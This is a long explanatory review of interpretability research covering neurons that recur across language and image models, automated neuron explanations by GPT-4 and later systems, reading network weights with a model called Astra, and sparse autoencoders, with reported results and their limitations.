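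The DINOv3 family of image models did not follow the pattern at all. Its training method adds a constraint that keeps internal activations similar to those from earlier in training, and the researchers suspect that this changes how features are arranged among neurons. The study also only paired models of similar size, so it doesn't show whether a neuron labelled in a model with 100 million parameters has a counterpart in one with 30 billion.

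### Why important features might recur

To explain the falling share, the researchers propose a model of how a network divides its neurons among features. They assume the network is in superposition at every size.

The model ranks features by importance, which is how much the network's error falls if the network represents a feature well. The importance of the feature at rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is greater than 1. If $\beta$ is 2, the second feature is a quarter as important as the first, and the tenth is a hundredth as important.

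Each feature also has an isolation score, $s_r$. To calculate it, take the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly and divide the variance due to the feature by the variance due to everything else. At a score of 3, the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance. The network then chooses the scores that maximise

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

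Because of the logarithm, making a clean neuron cleaner brings less and less benefit. The limit on the right makes the total isolation available proportional to the number of neurons, with $\kappa$ as a constant.

At the best allocation, a little extra isolation is equally useful for every feature that has any. That gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

for features above a cutoff rank $r_0$, and zero for the rest. The features with a score of zero still exist in the network, but only in mixtures. Two networks can mix them in different ways that work equally well, just as the three-feature network earlier gave the same outputs after a rotation.

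If a feature has isolation $s$ in both networks and the rest of each neuron's mixture is unrelated, the correlation between the two neurons should be $s/(1+s)$. With $\beta = 2$, a small network with a cutoff at rank 10 and a large one with a cutoff at rank 20 compare as follows:

| Feature's rank | Isolation in a small network | Correlation between two small networks | Isolation in a large network | Correlation between two large networks |
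|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.99 | 399 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.75 | 15 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a reliable match needs an isolation of at least 3. The small network then has five recurring features, and the large one has ten. Summing the scores over all ranks gives about 145 for the small network and 618 for the large one, so doubling the matches takes just over four times as many neurons. For large networks in general, the number of matches grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to $\beta \approx 1.67$.

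The fit to the scaling law is weak evidence for this explanation, because the researchers did not measure $\beta$ separately, and any exponent between 0 and 1 fits some value of $\beta$. Their simulations recovered the expected exponents, but they used artificial activations built from the model's own isolation scores. The simulations therefore test the mathematics and the matching method, not whether real networks divide up their neurons in this way.

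### A growing gap in selectivity

The model also predicts that, whatever the value of $\beta$, shared neurons become more selective as networks grow, while the others remain mixtures. Dravid and colleagues call this the Neuron Polarization Effect. In the table, for example, the fifth feature has a cleaner neuron in the large network than in the small one.

In language models, they measured selectivity by how strongly a neuron's output weights single out a few tokens, using kurtosis, the same statistic used to identify prediction neurons in GPT-2. Average kurtosis rose with model size among Pythia's Rosetta neurons but stayed near the value for a bell curve among its other neurons. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same trend. This measure covers only direct effects on the vocabulary, so it would miss a neuron like 945.

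For image models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most strongly and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. They did this for five sets of 100 Rosetta neurons and five sets of 100 others at each model size. As the models grew, GPT-5.4 judged more of the Rosetta neurons monosemantic and fewer of the others. These judgments rely on top-activating examples, which can miss what activates a neuron less strongly. In a check on 500 neurons, GPT-5.4 used the examples to predict which new images would activate a neuron and was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, but it only had to distinguish very strong activations from weak ones.

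The two measures have different flaws but show the same trend, so the evidence for a growing gap between the populations is fairly convincing. The measures don't show that any particular Rosetta neuron has only one meaning.

A larger network's cutoff is also further down the ranking, so it should share neurons for rarer subjects. To check this, the researchers looked at the sources of each neuron's top 20 passages. In larger Pythia models, code and mathematics made up more of the Rosetta neurons' top passages, relative to their share of the Pile. Randomly chosen unshared neurons showed no such shift. All the Pythia models learned from the same text, so the shift did not come from larger models seeing more code.

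The most practical test used two neurons in layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B. Both had JavaScript-related labels, based on the examples from the Pile that activated them most, but only one had a match in OPT. The researchers used each neuron to pick JavaScript out of CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages. They ranked all the functions by the neuron's average activation and kept the highest-ranked ones, up to 16 million tokens, about the amount of JavaScript in the collection. Then they fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 model on each selection and tested it on new JavaScript.

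| How the functions were chosen | F1 | Perplexity on new JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | n/a | 6.73 |
| At random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| By the unshared neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| By the Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| By the correct language labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

F1 combines how much of the selection was JavaScript with how much of the JavaScript was selected. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. The Rosetta neuron found nearly all the JavaScript. The unshared neuron was barely better than random selection at finding it, and the researchers' examples of the text it selected include a lot of PHP, another web programming language. Its selections were still more useful for training than a random selection, probably because the code was similar to JavaScript.

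This is a strong example of a neuron label that works on new data, unlike the song label for BERT's neuron 221. It also shows how little top-activating examples can reveal, since they suggested similar labels for both neurons. But the comparison covers only one neuron of each kind and one programming language, so it doesn't show how often a match in another model would separate good labels from bad ones.

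### Interpretable units and their counterparts

If selective neurons are more likely to recur, a neuron's interpretability should help predict whether it has a counterpart in other networks. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, derive the same prediction from a different theory. They study when training leads a network to recover the separate variables behind its data, such as an object's colour and size. One of their proofs shows that, under some further assumptions about the data, each neuron represents exactly one variable if the network has as many neurons as variables, its activations can't be negative and there is pressure to keep them small.

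For example, suppose two independent variables are never negative, and each has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 2. A neuron that copies one of them has a mean squared activation of 2. A neuron that adds 0.71 times each has the same variance, but its mean squared activation is 3, because both variables can only raise its activation. Pressure to keep activations small therefore favours the neuron that copies a single variable.

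Training doesn't always reach this solution. With five variables and no penalty on large weights, only three of ten simulated networks came close to having one variable per neuron within a million training updates. With a suitable penalty, all ten did. The proof also doesn't apply directly to a network in superposition.

To test the prediction on real networks, Zhou and Klindt gave each unit an automatic interpretability score, based on how well example inputs predict its response to other inputs. They then found each unit's strongest correlation, positive or negative, with any unit in a second system.

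- **Image models:** More interpretable units had closer counterparts in all 12 comparisons among four networks.
- **Language models:** The relationship was weaker among GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama. The test used single words, so it doesn't show whether the units also match on running text.
- **Monkeys:** The researchers compared 58 neurons in one macaque with 110 in another, using recordings from a brain region involved in recognising objects. The correlation between interpretability and match quality was 0.158 in one direction and 0.135 in the other. If there were no relationship, results at least this large would occur about 10% and 31% of the time, so the monkey data are too weak to support the prediction.

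The image result is good evidence that units that recur across models tend to be more interpretable, although the units came only from late layers. In the two transformers, the units were coordinates of a summary vector, like the 768 BERT coordinates, rather than MLP neurons.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives another reason for individual units to match. It proves that if two networks solve a sufficiently hard task with little to spare, and their adjacent layers contain the same information up to a weighted mixture, their individual units must also match. Larger models may have more to spare, which could also explain why a smaller share of their neurons match. The scaling law alone is therefore not enough to establish the capacity model.

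### What makes two neurons the same

A correlation shows that two neurons activate on the same inputs, but calling them the same neuron usually also implies that they have the same effects. For example, a neuron that promotes years in one model and a neuron that suppresses them in another could form a Rosetta pair despite having opposite effects.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways parts of two models can correspond. The examples below come from work on neurons and attention heads.

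| Kind of correspondence | What the two parts share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Entropy neurons adjust the model's confidence in five model families |
| Positional | Their layer or relative depth | The best matches for GPT-2 neurons are usually at a similar depth |
| Developmental | When they appear in training | Heads that attend to the previous token appear early in Pythia models of several sizes |
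| Relational | How they interact with other parts | A head that finds earlier repeats of a token works with one that tracks the previous token |
| Configurational | A region or pattern in the space of weights or activations | Entropy neurons write in directions that hardly affect any token |

Trott argues that two parts probably need to share only their function to count as doing the same thing. The other kinds of similarity add confidence and help researchers say exactly which part of a finding carries over. For instance, a claim that a certain neuron exists in the middle layers of every model could be right about the neuron's function but wrong about its position.

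To test the scheme, Trott studied attention heads that mostly attend to the token just before the current one. The study used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds at each size. At 16 points in training, Trott measured how much attention every head gave to the previous token in sentences from ten English stories.

At every model size, these heads appeared after around 1,000 training steps (about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens). In larger models they appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and ended up giving more attention to the previous token. The training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start low and rise at about the same time will correlate strongly, so the similar time of appearance is more informative than these correlations.

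The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest model, they tended to be in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and their positions differed even more between model sizes. Trott did not test how the heads affect the models' predictions, so the experiment supports the idea that the heads develop similarly across models but does not show whether they function similarly.

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, found a similar split between two code models from different companies, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. For 58 constructs in Python and 57 in Rust, Wilam measured the share of responding units that were specific to the construct by comparing prompts that use it, such as a prompt with a loop, with prompts that contain only its keyword, for example in a comment. Constructs with a high share in one model tended to have a high share in the other, with rank correlations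 of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the share peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in the Qwen model and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in the DeepSeek model.

Someone who copied a layer number from one model to the other would therefore look in the wrong layer. The exact gap is less certain, because Wilam used the same activation cutoff in both models even though their activations may differ in scale. For six Python constructs, the DeepSeek model had almost no active units before layer 10, so its early peak may be based on very few units. Wilam also recorded the output of each MLP block, so the units are probably coordinates of the residual stream rather than neurons.

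### Shared structure that no single neuron carries

Correlation can make a unit look more important than it is. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) examines a small network with 20 hidden units that had learned a counting task. The activations of two units closely followed the count. If those units stored the count, copying their activations from one sequence to another should have transferred it. After the copying, the network behaved as predicted only 39.9% of the time, and its mistakes followed no clear pattern, such as being off by one.

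Matching neurons by correlation can also miss a feature that two networks share. Suppose one network has a single neuron for French text, while another spreads that feature and 15 unrelated ones equally over 16 neurons. Each of the 16 neurons then has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{16} = 0.25$ with the French neuron, ignoring its sign, so a search for matching neurons would find no good counterpart in the second network. But if the 16 mixtures are perpendicular, a weighted sum of the neurons recovers the French feature exactly.

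*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) tested this idea in toy models. Replacing the neurons with the learned units of a sparse autoencoder, called latents, typically raised the similarity scores between networks. Image models showed similar increases. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives the effect mathematically for several standard similarity measures. The scores depend on both which features each network has and how it overlaps them, so two networks with identical features can look different.

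*Convergent Learning* (2015) found that image networks share spaces of activity but not axes. Its examples include spaces that involve four units in each network. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reported that language models handle syntax and meaning with overlapping sets of neurons, but that removing selected combinations of neurons, instead of single ones, could disrupt one function separately from the other. It found a similar separation between content and style in image models.

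Whole models may also share a set of features. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates the activations of several language models into a common space and trains one sparse autoencoder on four of them. Each input activates 32 of the autoencoder's 32,768 latents. For the same text, any two models shared about 24 of the 32, and the overlap was just as large for a fifth model, OLMo, which the autoencoder wasn't trained on. The translation step is meant to make the models comparable, so this overlap doesn't mean that their neurons would match without it.

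Comparing whole layers can instead make networks look more similar than they are. Suppose two networks compute the same two hidden values, but one outputs their sum and the other their difference. Their hidden layers match perfectly, but the networks compute different functions. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds that, in linear networks, accurately predicting one network's hidden activations from another's does not show that the two compute the same function.

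## Using language models to explain every neuron in GPT-2

A researcher who finds a neuron that recurs in several models still has to work out what it does. This usually means forming a hypothesis from the text that activates the neuron, looking for counterexamples and testing the neuron's effect on the output. Some neurons, like neuron 945 in GPT-2 Medium, also require specialist knowledge to interpret. Just reading the top-activating examples for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would take one person thirteen years, and the full process would take far longer.

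In May 2023 OpenAI published a way to give the first part of this job to GPT-4.

### Explaining, simulating and scoring

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, describes the procedure. OpenAI ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, it gave GPT-4 the 20 passages that activated the neuron most, with the activation at every token, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Given only this explanation and some text, GPT-4 then simulated the neuron by predicting its activation at every token. The explanation's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, the same measure that researchers use to match neurons between models.

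Suppose a neuron activates on "Saturday" and "Sunday" but on no other day, and GPT-4 explains it as "days of the week". Here are made-up activations for one sentence:

| | The | market | opens | on | Saturday | and | closes | on | Sunday | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Predicted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.99. The correct explanation, "weekend days", would lead to the same predictions and the same score. If we add the sentence "The market is shut on Monday and on Tuesday", the neuron's activation is 0 throughout the new sentence, but the simulator predicts 8 for both days, and the correlation over the two sentences falls to 0.66. So the score drops because of the error only if the text mentions a weekday.

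OpenAI scored each explanation on ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. This test usually doesn't reveal that an explanation is too broad. Suppose a neuron activates only on Saturday and Sunday, but its explanation is "days of the week". If one passage in a hundred mentions a day from Monday to Friday, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 5%. If the five strongly activating passages mention only weekends, the explanation keeps its near-perfect score about 95% of the time, although it is wrong for five of the seven days. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* makes the same argument with a neuron that activates on "2000" but not on "2001".

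OpenAI also had a stricter measure, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL is running:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{sim}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{sim}}$ is how much the model's next-token probabilities change after this replacement, and $D_{\text{mean}}$ is how much they change if the neuron is fixed at its average activation. If these are 0.01 and 0.04, the score is 0.75. A high score means that the simulator captured the part of the activation that affects the output, but it doesn't show what that effect is. This measure takes a lot of computing, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation, which it had found to be a reasonable substitute. It also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores.

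### The results in 2023

OpenAI released an explanation and a score for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly, but more than 1,000 reached 0.8 or higher, which OpenAI took to mean that they captured most of the neuron's behaviour on the text that activates it most strongly. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many of the interesting ones well.

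Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10, a correlation that accounts for only about 2% of the variance in a neuron's activations. Scores were even lower in deeper layers.

GPT-4's explanations were also worse than those written by human contractors. Specialists with time to run experiments might have done better than the contractors. More capable explainer models got higher scores, but the gains were slow, and scores dropped sharply as the explained model grew. OpenAI suspected that the later layers of large models are harder to explain.

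Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's responses to them. This procedure is closer to what a specialist does, and several later methods build on it.

OpenAI also tried explaining directions instead of neurons. It had GPT-4 explain a random direction in layer 10, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched the simulated ones, and repeated both steps. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. This comparison favours directions, because OpenAI adjusted them to raise their scores but left the neurons unchanged. A direction can also be easy to explain even if the model doesn't use it. Still, we would expect this result if the layer's features don't line up with its neurons.

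### Testing the highest-scoring explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, tested the explanations in the dataset that looked most trustworthy. About 1,700 explanations, the top 0.6%, scored at least 0.8, and the researchers took 300 of these at random. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each into a sentence. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for phrases that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fitted the explanation. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found that more than 95% were valid.

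Neurons activated on 64% of the phrases that fitted their explanations, and only 50% of the phrases that activated a neuron fitted its explanation. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", activated in a sentence about a music class on Wednesday but not in one about shopping for groceries on Thursday. It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, supposedly for four-digit years, activated in a sentence about revamping a website.

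The F1 score, which combines the two percentages, averaged 0.56. It was 0.00 when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons, so GPT-4's explanations contain some information about their neurons. But OpenAI's score didn't help to identify the accurate explanations, since its correlation with F1 was −0.1. All 300 explanations had OpenAI scores between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship is hard to see in such a narrow range. The test is also strict in that it counts any activation above zero as a response.

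Several neurons in a layer often have similar explanations, so Huang and colleagues also tested neurons in groups. They trained a linear probe on the activations of 1 to 16 neurons to detect the concept described in an explanation.

| Neurons given to the probe | F1 with similar explanations | F1 with random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

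Choosing 16 neurons by their explanations is barely better than choosing 16 at random. The researchers take the shrinking gap as a sign that most of the relevant neurons are already in the group. The high figure for random neurons also suggests that information about a concept is spread widely through the layer, as in the probing experiments on Pythia.

They then tested whether the neurons have the effects that their explanations imply. OpenAI had warned that its explanations describe only what activates a neuron, so this test goes beyond what OpenAI claimed, but anyone who wants to edit a model needs to know what its neurons affect. For example, a model given "The year after 2023 is" should continue with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The tasks they used included converting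 miles to kilometres, comparing years, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capital cities, and covered concepts that appear in about 80,000 of the explanations.

For each task, the team ranked the neurons by GPT-4's explanation scores, by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test sentences, or at random. They swapped the activations of the top 1%, then of larger groups up to the whole set. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons chosen by explanations about numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons chosen because their activations followed the concept. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons ranked by activations produced 80% of the effect, but that is still about 1,280 neurons. The team found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

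Redundancy may partly explain this, since the neurons a researcher doesn't edit may still encode the old year. Single neurons can matter too, like the one that switched Llama 3.1's answers from capitals to states. But using GPT-4's explanations to choose which neurons in GPT-2 XL to edit would mostly have worked no better than picking neurons at random.

### Vague and unstable descriptions

Some explanations are hard to test because it is unclear what they predict. One that GPT-4 wrote, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", might mean that the neuron responds only to periods or that it also responds to question marks. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", which is similarly vague. It is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers mozzarella, lasagne, or both. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language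 might be a better medium. Explanations would then be easier to test, but people would need training to read them.

The wording of the prompt also affects the explanation. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* compares five prompts. With four of them, GPT-4 explained neuron 541 in layer 5 as responding to the letters "amy", mostly at the end of words. With the fifth, it answered "adjectives related to texture", presumably because the passages contained words such as "creamy". That explanation was rated 2.6, and the others between 4.2 and 4.6.

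Neuron 674 in layer 42 is less clear. One prompt produced the explanation "phrases implying successful achievement or performance", rated 4.6, and another "phrases that indicate an evaluation or judgement", rated 4.8. The two sound similar, but only the second predicts that the neuron would activate on a scathing review.

Volunteers on Neuronpedia, a website where people can write explanations and compare their scores with GPT's, noticed similar problems. One complained that GPT's incorrect answer scored more points. Another wrote that the top-scoring explanation was "accurate by overgeneralizing", which is the weekend problem again. These are only anecdotes, but they come from people who tried to write explanations that scored higher than GPT's.

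### Automating the search for counterexamples

A language model can write both a neuron's description and the text used to test it. SASC, a method from Singh, Hsu and colleagues that Atkinson and Feucht review, has a model write passages that fit the description, then measures how many standard deviations they raise the neuron's average activation above its average on other text. If a neuron averages 0.2 on other text with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1.2 on the new passages, the score is 2. This would help with the weekend neuron, because a model writing about days of the week would soon mention Tuesday. It wouldn't reveal that the neuron also responds to something else, because every test passage is written to fit the description.

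SASC's developers tested it on artificial units whose meaning they knew. It recovered the correct description for 88% of the units, and for about 67% when the developers limited the available text or added a lot of noise. Atkinson and Feucht suspect these figures are too high, because the text SASC searched included the examples the artificial units were based on.

MAIA (2024), an agent for studying image networks, automates more of the experiment. It uses a version of GPT-4 that can process images. It can find the images that most activate a neuron, generate new ones, edit them, and use the results to choose its next experiment. If a neuron seems to respond to dogs on grass, MAIA can remove the grass and check whether the neuron still responds. For artificial neurons with known meanings, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those from an earlier one-step method, and slightly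 preferred them to descriptions by people with the same tools.

MAIA's developers also used it for a practical task. They gave it a network trained on pictures in which a dog's breed could be confused with the background. MAIA selected neurons that identified a breed whatever the background, and a classifier trained on those neurons did better on new pictures than one trained on all the neurons. This result is better evidence than a preference for one description over another, because choosing the wrong neurons would have lowered the classifier's accuracy.

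By 2024 the cost of describing a whole model had fallen a long way. The research lab Transluce described every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for about 4.6 cents each, or roughly $21,000 in total. It also had people describe a sample of neurons. On Transluce's automatic measure, the machine descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, so the first step of the work, proposing a plausible label, no longer needs a person. Human descriptions had scored higher in OpenAI's work a year earlier, but the two projects used different models and scoring systems, and a description written to do well on an automatic score has an advantage on it.

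*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys the many methods of this kind for neurons, attention heads and learned features. Most early methods give each neuron a single description, which will inevitably be vague or incomplete if the neuron is polysemantic. PRISM (2025) and *NeuronScope* give one neuron several descriptions.

NeuronScope starts with a model that lists every plausible pattern in the neuron's top passages. A second step breaks the list into separate conditions, and a third groups those with similar meanings. For one neuron this might leave a group about causes and another about the use of prepositions. A last step rewrites the description of each group about five times, checking after every attempt how well it predicts the neuron's activations on new text. The researchers tested four layers in each of three models:

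| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

The ranges cover the averages for different layers. Rewriting raised the average in every layer by about 0.05 to 0.10, but even the best average, 0.66, corresponds to less than half of the variance.

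The number of descriptions is harder to interpret. Llama's neurons may really have twice as many meanings as those of the other two models, or the grouping step may have split Llama's patterns more finely. The method also uses only strongly activating passages, so the count excludes any meaning that appears only at weaker activations. Since each description is scored on its own group of passages, good scores for all five don't show that together they cover everything the neuron responds to.

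### Reading the weights directly

All of these methods need inputs, and the BERT experiment showed that a description can only be as general as the inputs behind it. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) instead gave a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the 17,253 weights of a small network and asked which game the network played. Astra correctly answered Breakout, with 99% confidence, without running the network or using any tools. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* comments that even a specialist would struggle to do this.

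Astra named the right game for all four networks of this kind, and the right shape for three networks that generate pictures of shapes. Maier (2026) argues in *Weight-Space Programming* that the networks' layout revealed a lot about the answers. The games' input channels had labels such as "agent" and "obstacles", and one network's weights for the agent lay along the bottom row, where the paddle is in Breakout. In the shape networks, the last layer's weights are already close to pictures.

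These networks are also tiny. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra read raw weights only in networks with 17,000 to 172,000 of them. Llama 3.1 8B has more than 45,000 times as many weights as the largest of these networks. To analyse the weights of language models, Astra wrote Python programs, as a human researcher would.

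With Python, Astra found all the attention heads that copy earlier text in three small models that predict text one letter at a time, with no false positives. According to Maier, it used a method that Elhage and colleagues had published. It did worse at picking out a sycophantic model, one that flatters its users, from a pair of Gemma 3 models with 270 million parameters. Using only the weights, it failed in all four attempts. When it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts of its choice, it was right for all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

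Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, better at mathematics without training it. The model often gets stuck repeating itself. Astra traced these loops to a direction that the MLP blocks of two layers add to the residual stream, and removed that direction from 131,072 weights, 0.016% of the total. The model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that reached the length limit fell from 93% to 33%, which is good evidence that the edit worked by stopping the loops.

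Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, show that the edit is equivalent to a known form of steering. The prompt had mentioned loops as a possible problem, but not how to fix them. Astra read Qwen's answers, confirmed that loops were common, wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition, and used the difference in activations to find the direction. Wang, Hsu and colleagues compare this to the work of a clever researcher, which seems fair. Astra succeeded by combining weights with examples and experiments, and it worked with a direction rather than a neuron.

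### What still needs a specialist

Language models can now do every step of an investigation in at least some cases. They can automatically describe every neuron in a model. They can also search for counterexamples automatically, but they find only those they generate or those in the text they search. Testing effects is harder to do for every neuron, because somebody has to find a task on which the neuron should matter. Astra's repair started from a known kind of failure and a test that measured it, but neither is available for most neurons.

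Atkinson and Feucht conclude that the hard parts of interpretability are mainly conceptual, since researchers don't know which units to interpret or what form an interpretation should take. Faster labelling doesn't settle either question, and even a perfect description of everything that activates neuron 945 would not mention LayerNorm.

### Reusing a description in another model

OpenAI's explanations are listed by neuron number for one trained copy of GPT-2 XL. To use them for a copy trained from another seed, a researcher would first have to match neurons between the two copies, and most would probably have no close counterpart. Even when a well-explained neuron does have one, its explanation may leave out half of what activates it, so the researcher would still have to test the explanation on the new neuron.

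Explanations are more likely to hold for later versions of the same model, but those versions may process different text. OpenAI warned that a high-scoring explanation could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes a correlation rather than a mechanism.

Describing a neuron costs about five cents, so reusing old descriptions saves little money. It costs less to describe a new model from scratch than to employ someone to check which of the old descriptions still apply. The procedure is easy to transfer from GPT-2 to Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but it has to produce new descriptions for each model.

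## Replacing neurons with learned features

Because many neurons have no single meaning, researchers also look for better units in the same activations. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which represents activations as a combination of a few latents from a large learned set. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

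The team had first tried to train models whose neurons would each have one meaning. This failed even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time. To explain why, they imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The text has four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron responds to one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise guesses among the other three, so its average error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition.

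### The encoder and the decoder

For a list of activations $\mathbf{x}$, the encoder computes the activation of each latent $i$:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + b_i\bigr)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the original list from the latents:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction of length 1 in the space of neuron activations, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimise

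$$L = \lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, keeps most latents at zero. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion lists of activations, and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail.

For example, an SAE for the network with three features in two hidden units could have three latents, use the three feature directions as both its encoder and decoder weights, and have zero biases. When the second feature is active, the hidden units are (−0.5, 0.87). The encoder's sums are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so only the second latent is active. The latents therefore separate the second feature from the third, which the first hidden unit could not do. If the network is rotated, an SAE with equally rotated directions gives the same latent activations, so they do not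 depend on the choice of axes.

Sparsity makes reconstruction worse. Suppose an input needs only one latent, with a correct activation of 1. An activation of $a$ gives a loss of $(1-a)^2 + \lambda a$, where $\lambda a$ is the sparsity penalty. This loss is lowest at $a = 1-\lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ the penalty lowers the activation from 1 to 0.9. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and use TopK instead, which keeps the $k$ latents with the largest sums and sets the others to zero. Raising $k$ improves the reconstruction but gives researchers more latents to read for every token.

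### Are latents easier to read than neurons?

In the 2023 study, one of the researchers rated 162 units, a mix of neurons and latents, and found the latents much more interpretable. The researcher saw examples from each unit's whole range of activations, which avoids a common flaw of neuron labels. But ratings from a single member of the team that developed the method are weak evidence by present standards.

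In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 481 participants and two image networks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a learned direction, then chose which of two new images shared their pattern. They were more accurate for learned directions than for neurons, especially in deeper layers. The directions came from a different method, non-negative matrix factorisation, so the result supports learned directions in general rather than SAEs in particular.

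The comparison also favours directions somewhat. For each neuron, the researchers learned ten directions from the 300 images that activated it most strongly, and tested participants only on the direction that was most often the strongest. For a neuron that responds to cats and cars, this could be a direction for cats alone.

### Two dictionaries for the same model

If latents are the features a model really uses, a second SAE trained on the same model should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the SAE's seed, keeping the language model, the training text and the order of the text the same.

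Latents, like neurons, have no fixed order, so the researchers had to match them first. They compared the latents' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A1 has similarities of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65. Pairing A1 with its closest match, B1, would leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0.

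Paulo and Belrose matched latents between dictionaries trained from different random seeds, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs paired it with the same latent, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared only 30%. For Pythia-160M, two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents shared 42%. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of an average dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

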